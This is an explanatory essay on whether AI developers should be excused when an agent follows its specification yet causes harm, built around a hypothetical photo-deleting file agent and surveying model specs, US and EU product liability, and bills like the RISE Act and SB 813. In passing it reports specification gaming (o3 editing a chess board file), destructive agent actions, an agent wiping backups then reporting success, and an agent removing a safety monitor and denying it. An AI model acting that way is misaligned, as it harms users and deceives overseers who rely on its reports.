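# Should a developer be excused when an AI agent followed its specification and still caused harm?

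## What it means for an AI agent to follow its specification

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by itself, using tools such as files, web browsers and payment accounts. The developer, meaning whoever builds or trains the agent, normally writes a specification of how it should behave. This can be anything from a published document of principles to an internal list of design requirements. Sometimes an agent follows its specification and still destroys someone's data, injures a person or breaks into another company's systems. The victim wants compensation, and the developer replies that the agent did what it was supposed to do. Answers to that reply in law and legal scholarship range from a full excuse to none.

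Suppose a consumer buys an agent to look after the files on the family computer. The disk is almost full, so the consumer tells the agent to free some space. The developer's specification allows the agent to delete, without asking, any file that nobody has opened for two years. The agent deletes the only copy of the family's photo archive, which nobody has opened in that time.

If the specification had instead required the agent to ask before deleting such files, and the agent had deleted the archive without asking, the family would have lost the same photographs. But the agent's conduct would have been a deviation from its specification, whereas in the original case it matched the specification (conformance). A good deal of law depends on which of the two happened.

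Both versions are plausible. In the October 2025 edition of its behaviour document, OpenAI (2025) illustrated the risk of a misunderstood task with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, posted on the public bug tracker for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, lasertiger alleged that the agent wrecked the software that starts and manages the server's services, costing more than $10,000. This account comes from one anonymous customer and is unconfirmed, but a court hearing such a complaint would have to decide whether the agent followed its specification or deviated from it.

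### Four layers of specification

When someone says an AI agent followed its specification, "specification" may mean any of at least four things, which different people write.

The most visible kind of specification is the published behaviour document. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models, though some models that Anthropic builds for specialised uses do not fully fit it. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The company announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

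The training objective sits beneath the document and is whatever the training process actually rewards. A text in English can't change a model by itself, so the developer has to turn it into examples and scores. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic data (training text that a model writes) and to rank a model's responses. Anything lost in that conversion may also be missing from the agent. For example, if the developer of the file agent scored it in training by the gigabytes it freed, the objective contained nothing about photographs.

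The deployer's instructions come next, and the user's request comes last. The deployer is the business that uses the agent to serve its customers or for its own work. OpenAI, a little confusingly, calls deployers "developers". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models, deployers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work.

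OpenAI ranks these instructions in a "chain of command". From highest to lowest, the 2025 edition listed "root" rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, OpenAI's system messages, the deployer's instructions, the user's requests, and guidelines that context alone can override. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the editions and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 revision.

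An agent can satisfy one layer of its specification and breach another. Suppose a software firm had built the file agent on an OpenAI model trained under the 2025 edition, and had written the two-year rule itself. The agent would have done what the user asked, by freeing disk space, and what the firm allowed. But OpenAI listed deleting files on a user's computer among the side effects that a model should minimise, especially when they are irreversible, and placed that principle at root level. One of its worked examples is similar. When a user asks for help clearing out old promotional emails, the compliant assistant offers to archive them and to show the user a list of newsletters before it unsubscribes from any, while the non-compliant one starts deleting in bulk. By that standard, the file agent would have broken its specification when it deleted the photographs.

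But the firm could reply that, in the same edition, OpenAI let a deployer build the agent's "scope of autonomy" into the product's design, including which side effects are acceptable. A two-year rule looks a lot like such a scope, so the same document supports two different verdicts on the deletion.

Whether an agent followed its specification also depends on which version applied. In October 2026 OpenAI moved the control of side effects from root level to user level, so, as Mowshowitz notes, a user can explicitly override it. (Mowshowitz also reports an AI model's opinion that this changes little, given what users could already do.) If a consumer says "delete whatever you like and don't bother me", the deletion may now conform to the specification. OpenAI had also revised the document in August, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and under the 2025 edition a model was to follow the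 version OpenAI had trained it on.

An agent can also disobey its deployer by following its developer's guidance. If it stops to ask about every old file, it respects OpenAI's caution about side effects but disobeys a deployer who told it never to interrupt the customer.

A developer who pleads conformance therefore has to say which layer of the specification the agent followed, and the choice can decide the case. How general the specification is matters just as much. An agent can follow a narrow rule like the two-year rule exactly and still do something awful. The current Model Spec is much broader. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the model to understand what people actually want rather than follow instructions word for word. Hardly anyone who asks for disk space wants to lose the family photographs, so under a specification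 like that the deletion is very probably a deviation. The excuse helps developers most when their rules are narrow and permissive.

### Meeting the letter and defeating the purpose

Specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of an objective while defeating its purpose, falls between plain obedience and plain disobedience. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a clear example. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told OpenAI's model o3 to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine it cannot beat. The model edited the file that stored the board. It hacked its environment in 88% of its runs and won no game fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs.

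Ward writes that "nothing malfunctioned," which is what makes the case legally awkward. The models pursued the objective they had. The percentages are poor evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because the researchers chose a game with no honest way to win, and both models are now old. But the experiment shows that a system can satisfy an instruction such as "win" in a way the person who wrote it never had in mind.

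The photo case is different because the developer had authorised the very act that did the damage. A closer example of gaming would be an agent that is asked to free 50 gigabytes of space, wipes the family's backups because they are the largest files on the disk, and then reports success. This conforms to the literal request but not to a specification that includes the request's purpose. OpenAI's specification does include purpose. The 2025 edition required models to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions. Mowshowitz reports that the current edition discusses this at greater length and adds that a model should not get round a prohibition through delegation or indirect action.

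### Why a trained agent is unlike a machine built from drawings

An engineer who designs a washing machine draws each part, and the factory makes the part from the drawing. If the machine floods the kitchen, an inspector can check whether the broken valve matches its drawing.

A trained agent has no such drawing. The developer states the intended behaviour, collects examples, scores the model's outputs, and lets an algorithm adjust a vast number of internal values until the scores improve. Nobody writes a line of code that determines what happens to the photo archive. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) stresses that an agent's route to a goal is not pre-programmed. Its behaviour is also non-deterministic, so the same request can lead to different conduct on different occasions.

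OpenAI acknowledges that a model's behaviour can differ from its specification. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". It describes the behaviour OpenAI wants but not how the company produces it. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the present, so training may lag behind the text. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can never cover every situation that arises in real use, such as a folder of wedding pictures inside a directory called "old_stuff". A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. If a file agent's training examples all involved office documents, it might learn to ask before deleting those but not before deleting photographs. That would produce the variant of the photo case even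 though nobody at the developer had chosen that behaviour.

OpenAI publishes tests of how well its models comply with the Spec, and in October 2026 it conceded that the models "do not yet fully reflect" it. A week earlier, as Constantin notes, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

In a washing machine, a deviation from the specification is a manufacturing accident that most units escape. In a trained agent, some deviation is always present, and the developer says so in advance. When OpenAI finds that training has taught behaviour inconsistent with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec until the two agree. This is a sensible way to maintain a living document, but it also means that the developer can rewrite the specification it might later claim in court to have followed.

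### The legal terms

Most of the relevant law is tort law, under which an injured person (the claimant, or plaintiff in the United States) can claim compensation from someone they have no contract with. Tort claims typically require material damage, as Interface points out. A lost photo archive is a borderline case, although the European Union's revised product liability directive expressly counts the destruction of private data as damage.

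Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done and whether that person could have foreseen this kind of harm. American courts sometimes use the Learned Hand test, under which the defendant is liable only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm (Herbosch, 2025, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*). In a hypothetical case where one customer in 10,000 loses an archive worth $2,000, the expected harm is 20 cents per customer. A developer who could have added a confirmation prompt for less than that but didn't would be negligent under this test.

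The test concerns the developer's conduct, so whether the agent followed its specification does not settle it either way. A developer can write a careless rule that the agent follows perfectly, or write a careful rule and train diligently and still get an agent that strays. The user's conduct may matter too. Interface asks whether, when an agent misreads a vague request, the user should have worded it better or the developer should have made an agent that copes with ambiguity.

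Under strict liability, a defendant is liable even if it took reasonable care. In product law, however, the claimant usually still has to show a defect. Under EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. American law distinguishes manufacturing defects, where the product departs from its intended design, from design defects, where the design itself is at fault. Herbosch observes that harmful AI outputs usually fall under design defects, where a standard close to negligence applies.

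The claimant generally carries the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence leaves the court undecided. This burden is heavy for victims of AI agents because the developer, not the victim, has the logs, the training records and the expertise. Herbosch notes that the EU considered presuming a causal link once a victim of AI-related harm had shown both harm and fault, but never adopted the proposal.

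The burden of proof also explains why it matters whether a developer denies a defect or proves a defence. The claimant must prove the defect, so a developer who denies it, by arguing that an agent with a two-year rule is as safe as anyone has a right to expect, wins if the court cannot decide. A developer who raises a defence concedes for the sake of argument that the agent was defective and gives a reason to be excused anyway. The developer must prove that defence, and loses if the court cannot decide. "It followed its specification" could be used as either a denial or a defence. Suppose the agent's logs have vanished and nobody can tell whether it asked before deleting. The family gets no compensation if it has to prove that the agent deviated from its specification, but the developer has to pay if it bears the burden of proving that the agent conformed.

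Four rules compete to decide the photo case.

1. Under a full excuse, the developer owes nothing when the agent followed its specification, so the family can recover in the variant but not in the original case.
2. Under a rule of unreasonable design, the developer pays for a conforming agent only if the specification itself was unreasonable, for instance because a cheap confirmation step would have saved the photographs.
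3. Under a rule with a development-risk defence, the developer pays for a defective agent unless it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.
4. Under a rule with no excuse, the developer pays for the harm that its agent causes, whatever the specification said and however careful the developer was.

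## The view that following the specification should excuse the developer

A full excuse would treat the specification like a promise, making the developer liable only when the agent departs from it. Developers would still have many claims to pay, because every trained agent sometimes does.

The first argument for this rule is that it lets developers plan. A developer has to decide how the file agent treats old files before release. Suppose it sets the cutoff at two years, and a court later holds that a careful developer would have chosen five, or exempted photographs. The developer could easily have met either requirement if it had known. But it can't comply with a duty that a judge first announces after the agent has deleted the photographs, and it will struggle to insure against one. This problem is worse for AI developers than for most manufacturers. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot,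 and the Net*, raises many doubts about immunity for developers but agrees that AI lacks clear development standards that courts could use to determine what reasonable care requires.

Users also choose agents for their stated behaviour. Some customers want an agent that asks about every file, while others want one that works without asking. If the developer must pay whenever the faster agent deletes something valuable, it will make the agent ask again or charge every customer to cover the losses of a few. Fully excusing the developer lets customers who want speed buy it and accept the risk themselves.

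Finally, outsiders can judge a published specification before anyone gets hurt. A court would examine the two-year rule after it had destroyed an archive, whereas a journalist or a rival could point out on the day of publication that families rarely open their old photographs. A developer who fears lawsuits also has a reason to keep its documents vague and its test results private. As Haykel describes it, the hope behind immunity is that developers who no longer fear liability would open up their safety practices, and auditors could then catch problems early.

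These arguments have two weaknesses. The planning argument supports telling developers their duties in advance, but not letting them write those duties themselves, since a regulator's rule or an industry standard would give them the same certainty. The argument from choice applies only when the victim made a choice. The family did buy the agent, though they probably never read the clause on old files, but a company makes no such choice when someone else's agent breaks into its systems. Haykel adds that users usually lack the expertise and control to prevent such harm, while developers control the design, the training data and the safeguards.

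### Building to someone else's plans

The law already excuses some defendants who followed a specification. In the United States, the contract-specification defence protects a maker who builds to a customer's plans. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, the maker loses this protection if the plans are so obviously bad that a competent contractor would see a grave danger in them.

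If a storage company hires a contractor to build a file agent and supplies the two-year rule in writing, the contractor could plead this defence when the agent erases a customer's photographs. The customer would answer that any competent programmer knows not to erase the only copy of something without asking. American courts disagree about whether the defence applies to strict liability claims. In *Michalko v. Cooke Color & Chemical* (1982), a company had rebuilt an industrial press to the press owner's plans, without safety devices, and the press then injured a worker. New Jersey's supreme court refused to excuse the company.

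The government contractor defence is stronger. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The US Supreme Court held that a military contractor escapes liability for a design defect under state law if it meets three conditions:

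1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court explained that the first two conditions ensure that a government officer, and not merely the contractor, considered the design feature. The third removes the contractor's incentive to keep quiet about risks. The Court also gave an example: if an official orders stock helicopters by model number and they happen to have hatches that open outwards, the government has no significant interest in that feature for the defence to protect. A government agency that buys an AI agent off the shelf seems to be in much the same position. A specification that requires an agent to minimise harm and respect human agency is also too vague to count as "reasonably precise".

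The European Union's revised product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), contains two comparable excuses. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under Article 11(1)(d), a company escapes liability if it proves that the defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". This excuse covers only what the law required. A developer could use it if a statute ordered file agents to erase anything unopened for two years, but would remain liable if the statute merely allowed that rule, because the developer would have chosen it.

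California already requires large developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a European statute did the same, a developer could also argue that the law required it to follow its own document. This argument would probably fail, because the statute would require the developer to have a framework but not to include any particular dangerous rule in it.

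### When a model supplier can blame the company that built the agent

The other European excuse, Article 11(1)(f), protects the maker of a defective component if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. The directive treats software as a product and allows components to be intangible, so an AI model inside another company's agent can plausibly qualify as a component.

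Suppose a software firm builds the file agent on a model from a large supplier. If the firm wrote the two-year rule and the model applied it, the supplier has a good defence, since the defect lies in the firm's design. The supplier may not even need that defence, because a component maker is liable only if its component was defective and made the product defective. If the firm told the model to always ask before deleting, and the model deleted the archive anyway, the supplier can't blame the firm's design.

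Responsibility is harder to assign when a firm gives the model permission to delete files, tells it to free some space, and leaves the rest to its judgment. The supplier will say that nobody should design a product with unrestricted deletion and no backup, and the firm will reply that a model sold for agent work should handle such a task safely. The firm's argument may be stronger if the supplier's own behaviour document lists irreversible deletion among the things its models should avoid, as OpenAI's did in 2025, because the firm can say that it relied on the document.

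The part of the defence about instructions will probably help fewer model suppliers than the part about design. It covers instructions given to the component's *maker*, and a firm that rents the same model as thousands of other customers gives the maker none. A system prompt (the standing text that a deployer gives a model before any user's request) is an instruction to the model, so it fits more naturally under the product's design. A supplier who trains a special version to a customer's order has a stronger case under the instructions part. A developer who makes both the model and the agent can't use Article 11(1)(f) at all, because no other manufacturer designed the product.

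Even if the supplier's defence succeeds, the family can claim from the software firm as manufacturer of the agent, so the defence determines which company pays. If both companies are liable, the family can recover from either, and the one that pays can generally seek a contribution from the other. Neither company can use its terms of service to avoid liability, because Article 15 forbids contracts that limit an injured person's rights under the directive.

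The main trouble with using these excuses as precedents is that the specification in each case came from a customer, a government, a legislature or the manufacturer of the finished product, rather than from the defendant. That outsider had its own reasons to care about the design and could have asked for a different one. None of the four excuses supports a developer who relies on its own specification, having written it, approved it and profited from it.

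### Whether publication or outside approval can supply the missing check

Defenders of the full excuse can reply that outsiders need not write the specification. It might be enough for them to see it, or for an independent body to approve it.

Publication is the weaker of these checks. It lets people object, but it doesn't require anyone to read the document or give anyone the power to veto it. The two-year rule could be online for a year without anyone reading it. In *Boyle*, by contrast, the government had to approve the specifications. Approval by an independent body is closer to that, provided that the body examines the rule that later causes the harm and doesn't depend on the developer for income. American legislators have tried both approaches.

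### The RISE Act: immunity for publishing

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, on 12 June 2025. It would protect developers from civil liability for errors that their AI products make while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them to serve a client. A developer would have to do the following:

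- Before deployment, publish a model card and a model specification, and keep both up to date.
- Give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.
- Update these documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. A developer who misses the deadline loses the immunity only if the delay causes the harm.
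- Avoid recklessness and wilful misconduct.

The model card describes the product's training data, evaluations, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards, at least as rigorously as the developer's peers do. The bill defines the model specification broadly, as the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden system prompts, any constitution used in training, and guidance given to human raters. Developers may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. These disclosures would reveal far more than a polished public statement of values, but they might still omit a purely numerical training score, such as one point per gigabyte freed.

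Sen. Cynthia Lummis's office, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), presented the bill as a way to set predictable standards, so that professionals could choose tools knowing how the developer meant the tools to behave. The professionals would remain responsible for their own advice. The argument from choice is strongest here, because a licensed professional has the training and the duty to check a tool. But the client may have had no say in which tool the professional used.

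Haykel objects that the scheme depends on industry standards that do not yet exist for AI. The most careless developers could also stay out, because participation is voluntary.

Another problem with citing the bill in support of a full excuse is that its protection does not depend on whether the product followed its specification. The bill protects developers against liability for "errors", which include failures to perform a task that the product represents itself as able to perform. Suppose an accountant uses the file agent while preparing a client's tax return, and the agent deletes the client's records. If the published specification required the agent to ask first, its failure to ask looks like an error, and the developer is immune. If the specification allowed the deletion, the agent did what its developer said it would, and it is unclear whether any error occurred. A court might still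 find one by treating the lack of a warning as a "material omission", which the definition also covers. On a literal reading, though, the bill could protect a developer whose agent violated its specification but not one whose agent followed it, which is the opposite of what a full excuse would do.

The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in the Senate Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

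Illinois considered a broader version of the same trade. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the bill would have excused developers of frontier models for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that these harms included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that it offered near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

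The bill was still in committee that spring. In July, Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which requires independent audits. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315.

### California's SB 813: immunity for outside approval

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have made certification a complete defence to liability when a certified AI product injured someone or damaged property, except for intentional misconduct. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025).

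Supporters liked the flexibility, and a group of academics and civil society experts argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency could. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praised the predictable framework in its commentary *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* but urged caution about who would do the certifying.

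That caution was reasonable. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. Certifiers would compete for developers' business, which would tempt them to lower their standards. They would also audit their own independence. The committee also gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, deploys it anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from either the company or the developer.

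Industry groups opposed the bill too, for different reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that its criteria were vague, and the trade association TechNet wanted the state to use established standards bodies. The Consumer Attorneys of California raised the strongest objection.

Courts can already treat a developer's compliance with a good standard as evidence of care. An automatic defence makes a difference only when the standard was inadequate, which is when the victim needs to be able to sue.

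In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence. The bill stalled that May and returned in a different form in January 2026. By July the author had accepted a clause under which an audit counts only as evidence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

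Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no safe harbour. Developers can choose to be audited under the state's standards, but in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for approving "independent verification organizations".

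These organisations may take payment at market rates from the companies they assess, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. Even so, independence may be hard to achieve. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack in which OpenAI's models took part, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website. The credits don't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but they do show that an outside check can be expensive and that the company being checked is likely to pay for it.

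### The two versions of the photo case

Under a full excuse, the family recovers only in the variant, and so only from the developer who wrote the more protective rule.

Publication would not change either result. The RISE Act wouldn't apply, since the family is not a professional serving a client. SB 813 as first introduced would have treated the two cases alike. If the agent had a certificate and a court counted lost files as property damage, the developer would have owed nothing, even when the agent broke its own rule. Under the law California passed, an audit is one piece of evidence in both cases.

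An excuse modelled on *Boyle* would be easier to defend. The developer would have to show that an independent body had approved the two-year rule itself, knowing what the developer knew about the risk to irreplaceable files. A general certificate of good practice would not be enough, because the certifier might never have considered what happens to a family's only copy of its photographs.

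## The view that the developer should answer only for an unreasonable design

Although no independent party approved the two-year rule before the agent deleted the photographs, a court can decide afterwards whether the rule was a sensible design for a file agent, and make the developer pay only if it wasn't. American product liability law already works roughly like this.

The best-known version is section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts are free to depart from it, but most have adopted its categories of defect. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law casebook, reprints the text:

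- A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised".
- It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.
- It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings could have done the same, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe.

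In the variant of the photo case where the agent broke its rule about asking first, the family can claim a manufacturing defect, and the developer's care in training and testing the agent is no defense. In the original case, the agent did what its specification allowed, so that claim fails. The court would instead consider whether the two-year rule was a bad design, and the family would have to point to a better one.

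*Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI also reprints, shows why it matters whether a defect is classed as one of manufacturing or design. Tiburicio Ledesma said that the rear axle assembly of his new pickup truck came apart as he drove, making him lose control and hit two parked cars. Ford said that the collision had broken the assembly. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury instructions did not require a departure from Ford's specifications or planned output. Without that requirement, jurors could have held Ford liable for its design without considering whether a safer one existed.

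### What consumers expect, and who has to prove what

The older consumer-expectation test, which doesn't require an alternative design, treats a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024) found that about half of the American states have abolished or restricted this test, mostly in favour of a risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that most courts now use some form of risk-utility test for designs, but few follow the Restatement in requiring the claimant to produce a reasonable alternative.

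The family would probably prefer the older test. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space doesn't expect to lose the only copy of their wedding pictures, whatever it would have cost to prevent the loss. The developer's best reply is to change what people expect, which Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out developers can do by giving users enough information and warnings. A clear notice at installation that the agent permanently deletes anything unopened for two years might defeat the claim, but a sentence on page 40 of a published specification probably wouldn't.

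California lets the claimant use either test. The leading case is *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), in which Tobriner wrote the state supreme court's opinion. Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on steeply sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped clear, but a falling piece of lumber seriously injured him. His expert said that outriggers, which are arms that steady a machine against the ground, would probably have prevented the accident. The maker had designed the loader without them, so comparing it with the maker's plans would not have shown whether it was defective.

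The court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design caused the injury and the maker fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Jurors may consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and other drawbacks would have been. Tobriner also rejected the full excuse, calling it an "extreme conclusion" that a claimant could never recover if the product matched its intended design.

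*Barker* favors claimants more than the Restatement does in two ways. The jury may judge the design with hindsight, whereas the Restatement covers only foreseeable risks, which usually excludes dangers that nobody could have discovered. The maker also bears the burden of proof on risks and benefits, because most of the evidence is technical and held by the maker. If nobody can establish how much a safer file agent would have annoyed its users, the family loses in a state that follows the Restatement but wins in California.

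Having both tests also limits how far disclosure protects a developer. Tobriner cited an earlier case in which the court allowed a finding of defect in a power mower with an unguarded hole, even though anyone could see the hole. By the same reasoning, a developer who advertises the two-year rule may satisfy the consumer-expectation test but still fail the risk-utility test.

### The confirmation prompt in numbers

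Suppose a confirmation prompt would cost the developer €1 per user per year, and that without it, one user in 1,000 each year loses an archive worth €3,000. The expected loss is €3,000 ÷ 1,000, or €3 per user per year. If the prompt would prevent every loss, spending €1 would save €3, so a design without it is very likely defective.

But prompts also make the agent less useful, which also matters under the test. If answering one takes 30 seconds and users value their time at €12 an hour, each prompt costs them 10 cents. Twenty prompts a year cost €2, which brings the total cost to €3 and makes the two designs equally good. With more than twenty, the prompts cost more than the photographs they save are worth.

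People also stop reading prompts. Herbosch describes "alert fatigue", in which someone who constantly has to override warnings becomes less vigilant about the ones that matter. If users click "yes" without looking, the prompt prevents only some of the losses. In general, leaving out a safer design is unreasonable when

share of losses prevented × €3 > cost of building it + usefulness lost.

| Alternative design | Expected loss prevented | Total cost | Result for the agent without it |
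|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that never bothers anyone | €3.00 | €1.00 | Probably defective |
| 10 prompts a year, all read | €3.00 | €2.00 | Probably defective |
| 30 prompts a year, all read | €3.00 | €4.00 | Probably not defective |
| 10 prompts a year, 60% of losses prevented | €1.80 | €2.00 | Probably not defective |
| One prompt a year, only for files with no other copy, 90% of losses prevented | €2.70 | €1.60 | Probably defective |

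The last row assumes that an agent that checks for other copies costs €1.50 to build, plus 10 cents for one interruption. This row matters most because the claimant chooses which alternative design to propose. A developer can show that constant prompts would ruin the product and still lose to a family whose expert proposes a single targeted prompt.

These results also depend heavily on what the photographs are worth. Many American courts are reluctant to compensate sentimental value. If the court values the archive at €500, the expected loss drops to 50 cents, and even the prompt that bothers nobody isn't worth spending €1 on. The family may also have to persuade an American court that lost files count as property damage.

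No court will have numbers this exact. In Herbosch's example of a self-driving car, the victim would have to show that the developer could reasonably have anticipated and tested for that particular crash, and there may be far too many possible crashes to test for. The two-year rule is easier to challenge because families obviously open old photographs rarely, and the safer alternative is a different sentence in the specification. If the agent had instead learned from its training to delete photographs, the family's expert would have to propose different training and show that it would have worked. So an explicit rule that the agent follows can make a design claim easier to prove.

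### Where learned behaviour belongs

Training an agent doesn't divide neatly into designing a product and manufacturing copies of it, the two stages that section 2 assumes. Suppose that the agent in the variant failed to ask about the photographs because all its training examples involved office documents. That could count as designing the agent badly or as making it badly, and the family would have to show that a better design existed only in the first case.

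There is a good argument for treating nearly all learned behaviour as part of an agent's design. Copying software rarely goes wrong, so every customer's agent has the same parameters and the same tendency to overlook photographs. The fault lies in choices about data, scoring and testing that the developer made once for every customer. On this view, American developers would mostly face the risk-utility test, and claimants would have to argue about engineering decisions they never saw.

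Herbosch would treat some flaws in training data as manufacturing defects rather than design defects. If the "product" includes the training process, the data is part of its design. If the product is only the finished set of internal values and the operations that turn a request into an action, the data is more like a raw material, and bad data resembles bad steel. Under this second reading, a developer whose training examples mislabelled family photographs as temporary files would be liable however careful it had been. Herbosch concedes that no established case law treats data this way, and that the right reading may depend on the circumstances, such as whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training.

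His proposal would help some victims, but it would treat victims of the same mistake differently depending on its cause. A family harmed because an agent was trained on mislabelled data would have a strict liability claim, while a family harmed because an agent generalised badly from good data would have to prove that a better design was available. Neither family could tell which claim it had without seeing the training records. Missing data is even harder to classify, because a developer could leave photographs out of the examples by accident or deliberately to save money.

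The case for the manufacturing label is simpler when the developer plans a feature and forgets to include it. Brookings Institution's *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* gives the example of an MRI-reading system whose maker tells customers that the system will learn from radiologists' feedback but, by an oversight, never builds that feature. If the file agent's confirmation step had been ordinary program code that somebody forgot to switch on, hardly anyone would call its absence a design choice.

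Sharkey argues that product liability should apply to AI, a question that interests her more than the label. Some courts have refused to treat software and other intangible things as products. She would have them consider mass production and the risk of widespread harm instead of tangibility. By that standard, a file agent sold to the general public is a product. But an agent trained on a single law firm's documents to imitate its work looks more like a service, and strict liability has traditionally not covered professional services.

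Sharkey would also have courts identify the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The developer could argue that this is the family, who should have kept a backup. But if a backup drive costs €50 and lasts five years, the backup costs €10 a year, compared with €1 for the prompt. The answer could be different for a business customer that already pays for backups and forgot to turn them on.

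The law professor Ryan Abbott would judge the machine's act instead of its design. In his 2018 article *The Reasonable Computer*, he proposed that a supplier who shows that its machine is safer than a reasonable person should face negligence instead of strict liability. The court would then ask whether the machine behaved as a reasonable person would have. A human assistant who deleted a family's only photographs to free up disk space would seem careless, which suggests liability in both versions of the photo case. But the assistant might also have been following an employer's two-year rule, and then it is natural to ask whether that rule was reasonable. For agents that follow explicit specifications, Abbott's test may still require judging the design.

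### Whether a published specification is the intended design

If a court treats a published behaviour document as the agent's "intended design", every harmful deviation from it counts as a manufacturing defect. The developer is then strictly liable for recurring accidents that no amount of care could have prevented.

The wording of the cases gives this reading some support. In *Barker*, Tobriner described a manufacturing defect as a difference from the maker's intended result or from other units of the same product line. In *Ledesma*, the Texas court compared the product with its "specifications or planned output". If a developer has written that its agent must ask before deleting photographs, and the agent deletes them without asking, it has plainly not produced the intended result.

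A developer has two replies. The first is that a behaviour document states a goal and isn't a blueprint. OpenAI similarly calls its Model Spec an interface, not an implementation. The second is that the developer always planned to sell an agent that obeys the document most of the time, so occasional failures are part of the design. But this reply would also excuse ordinary manufacturing defects, such as Tobriner's standard example of the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes without explanation. A bottler who knows the failure rate in advance can't escape strict liability by calling the failures part of the design.

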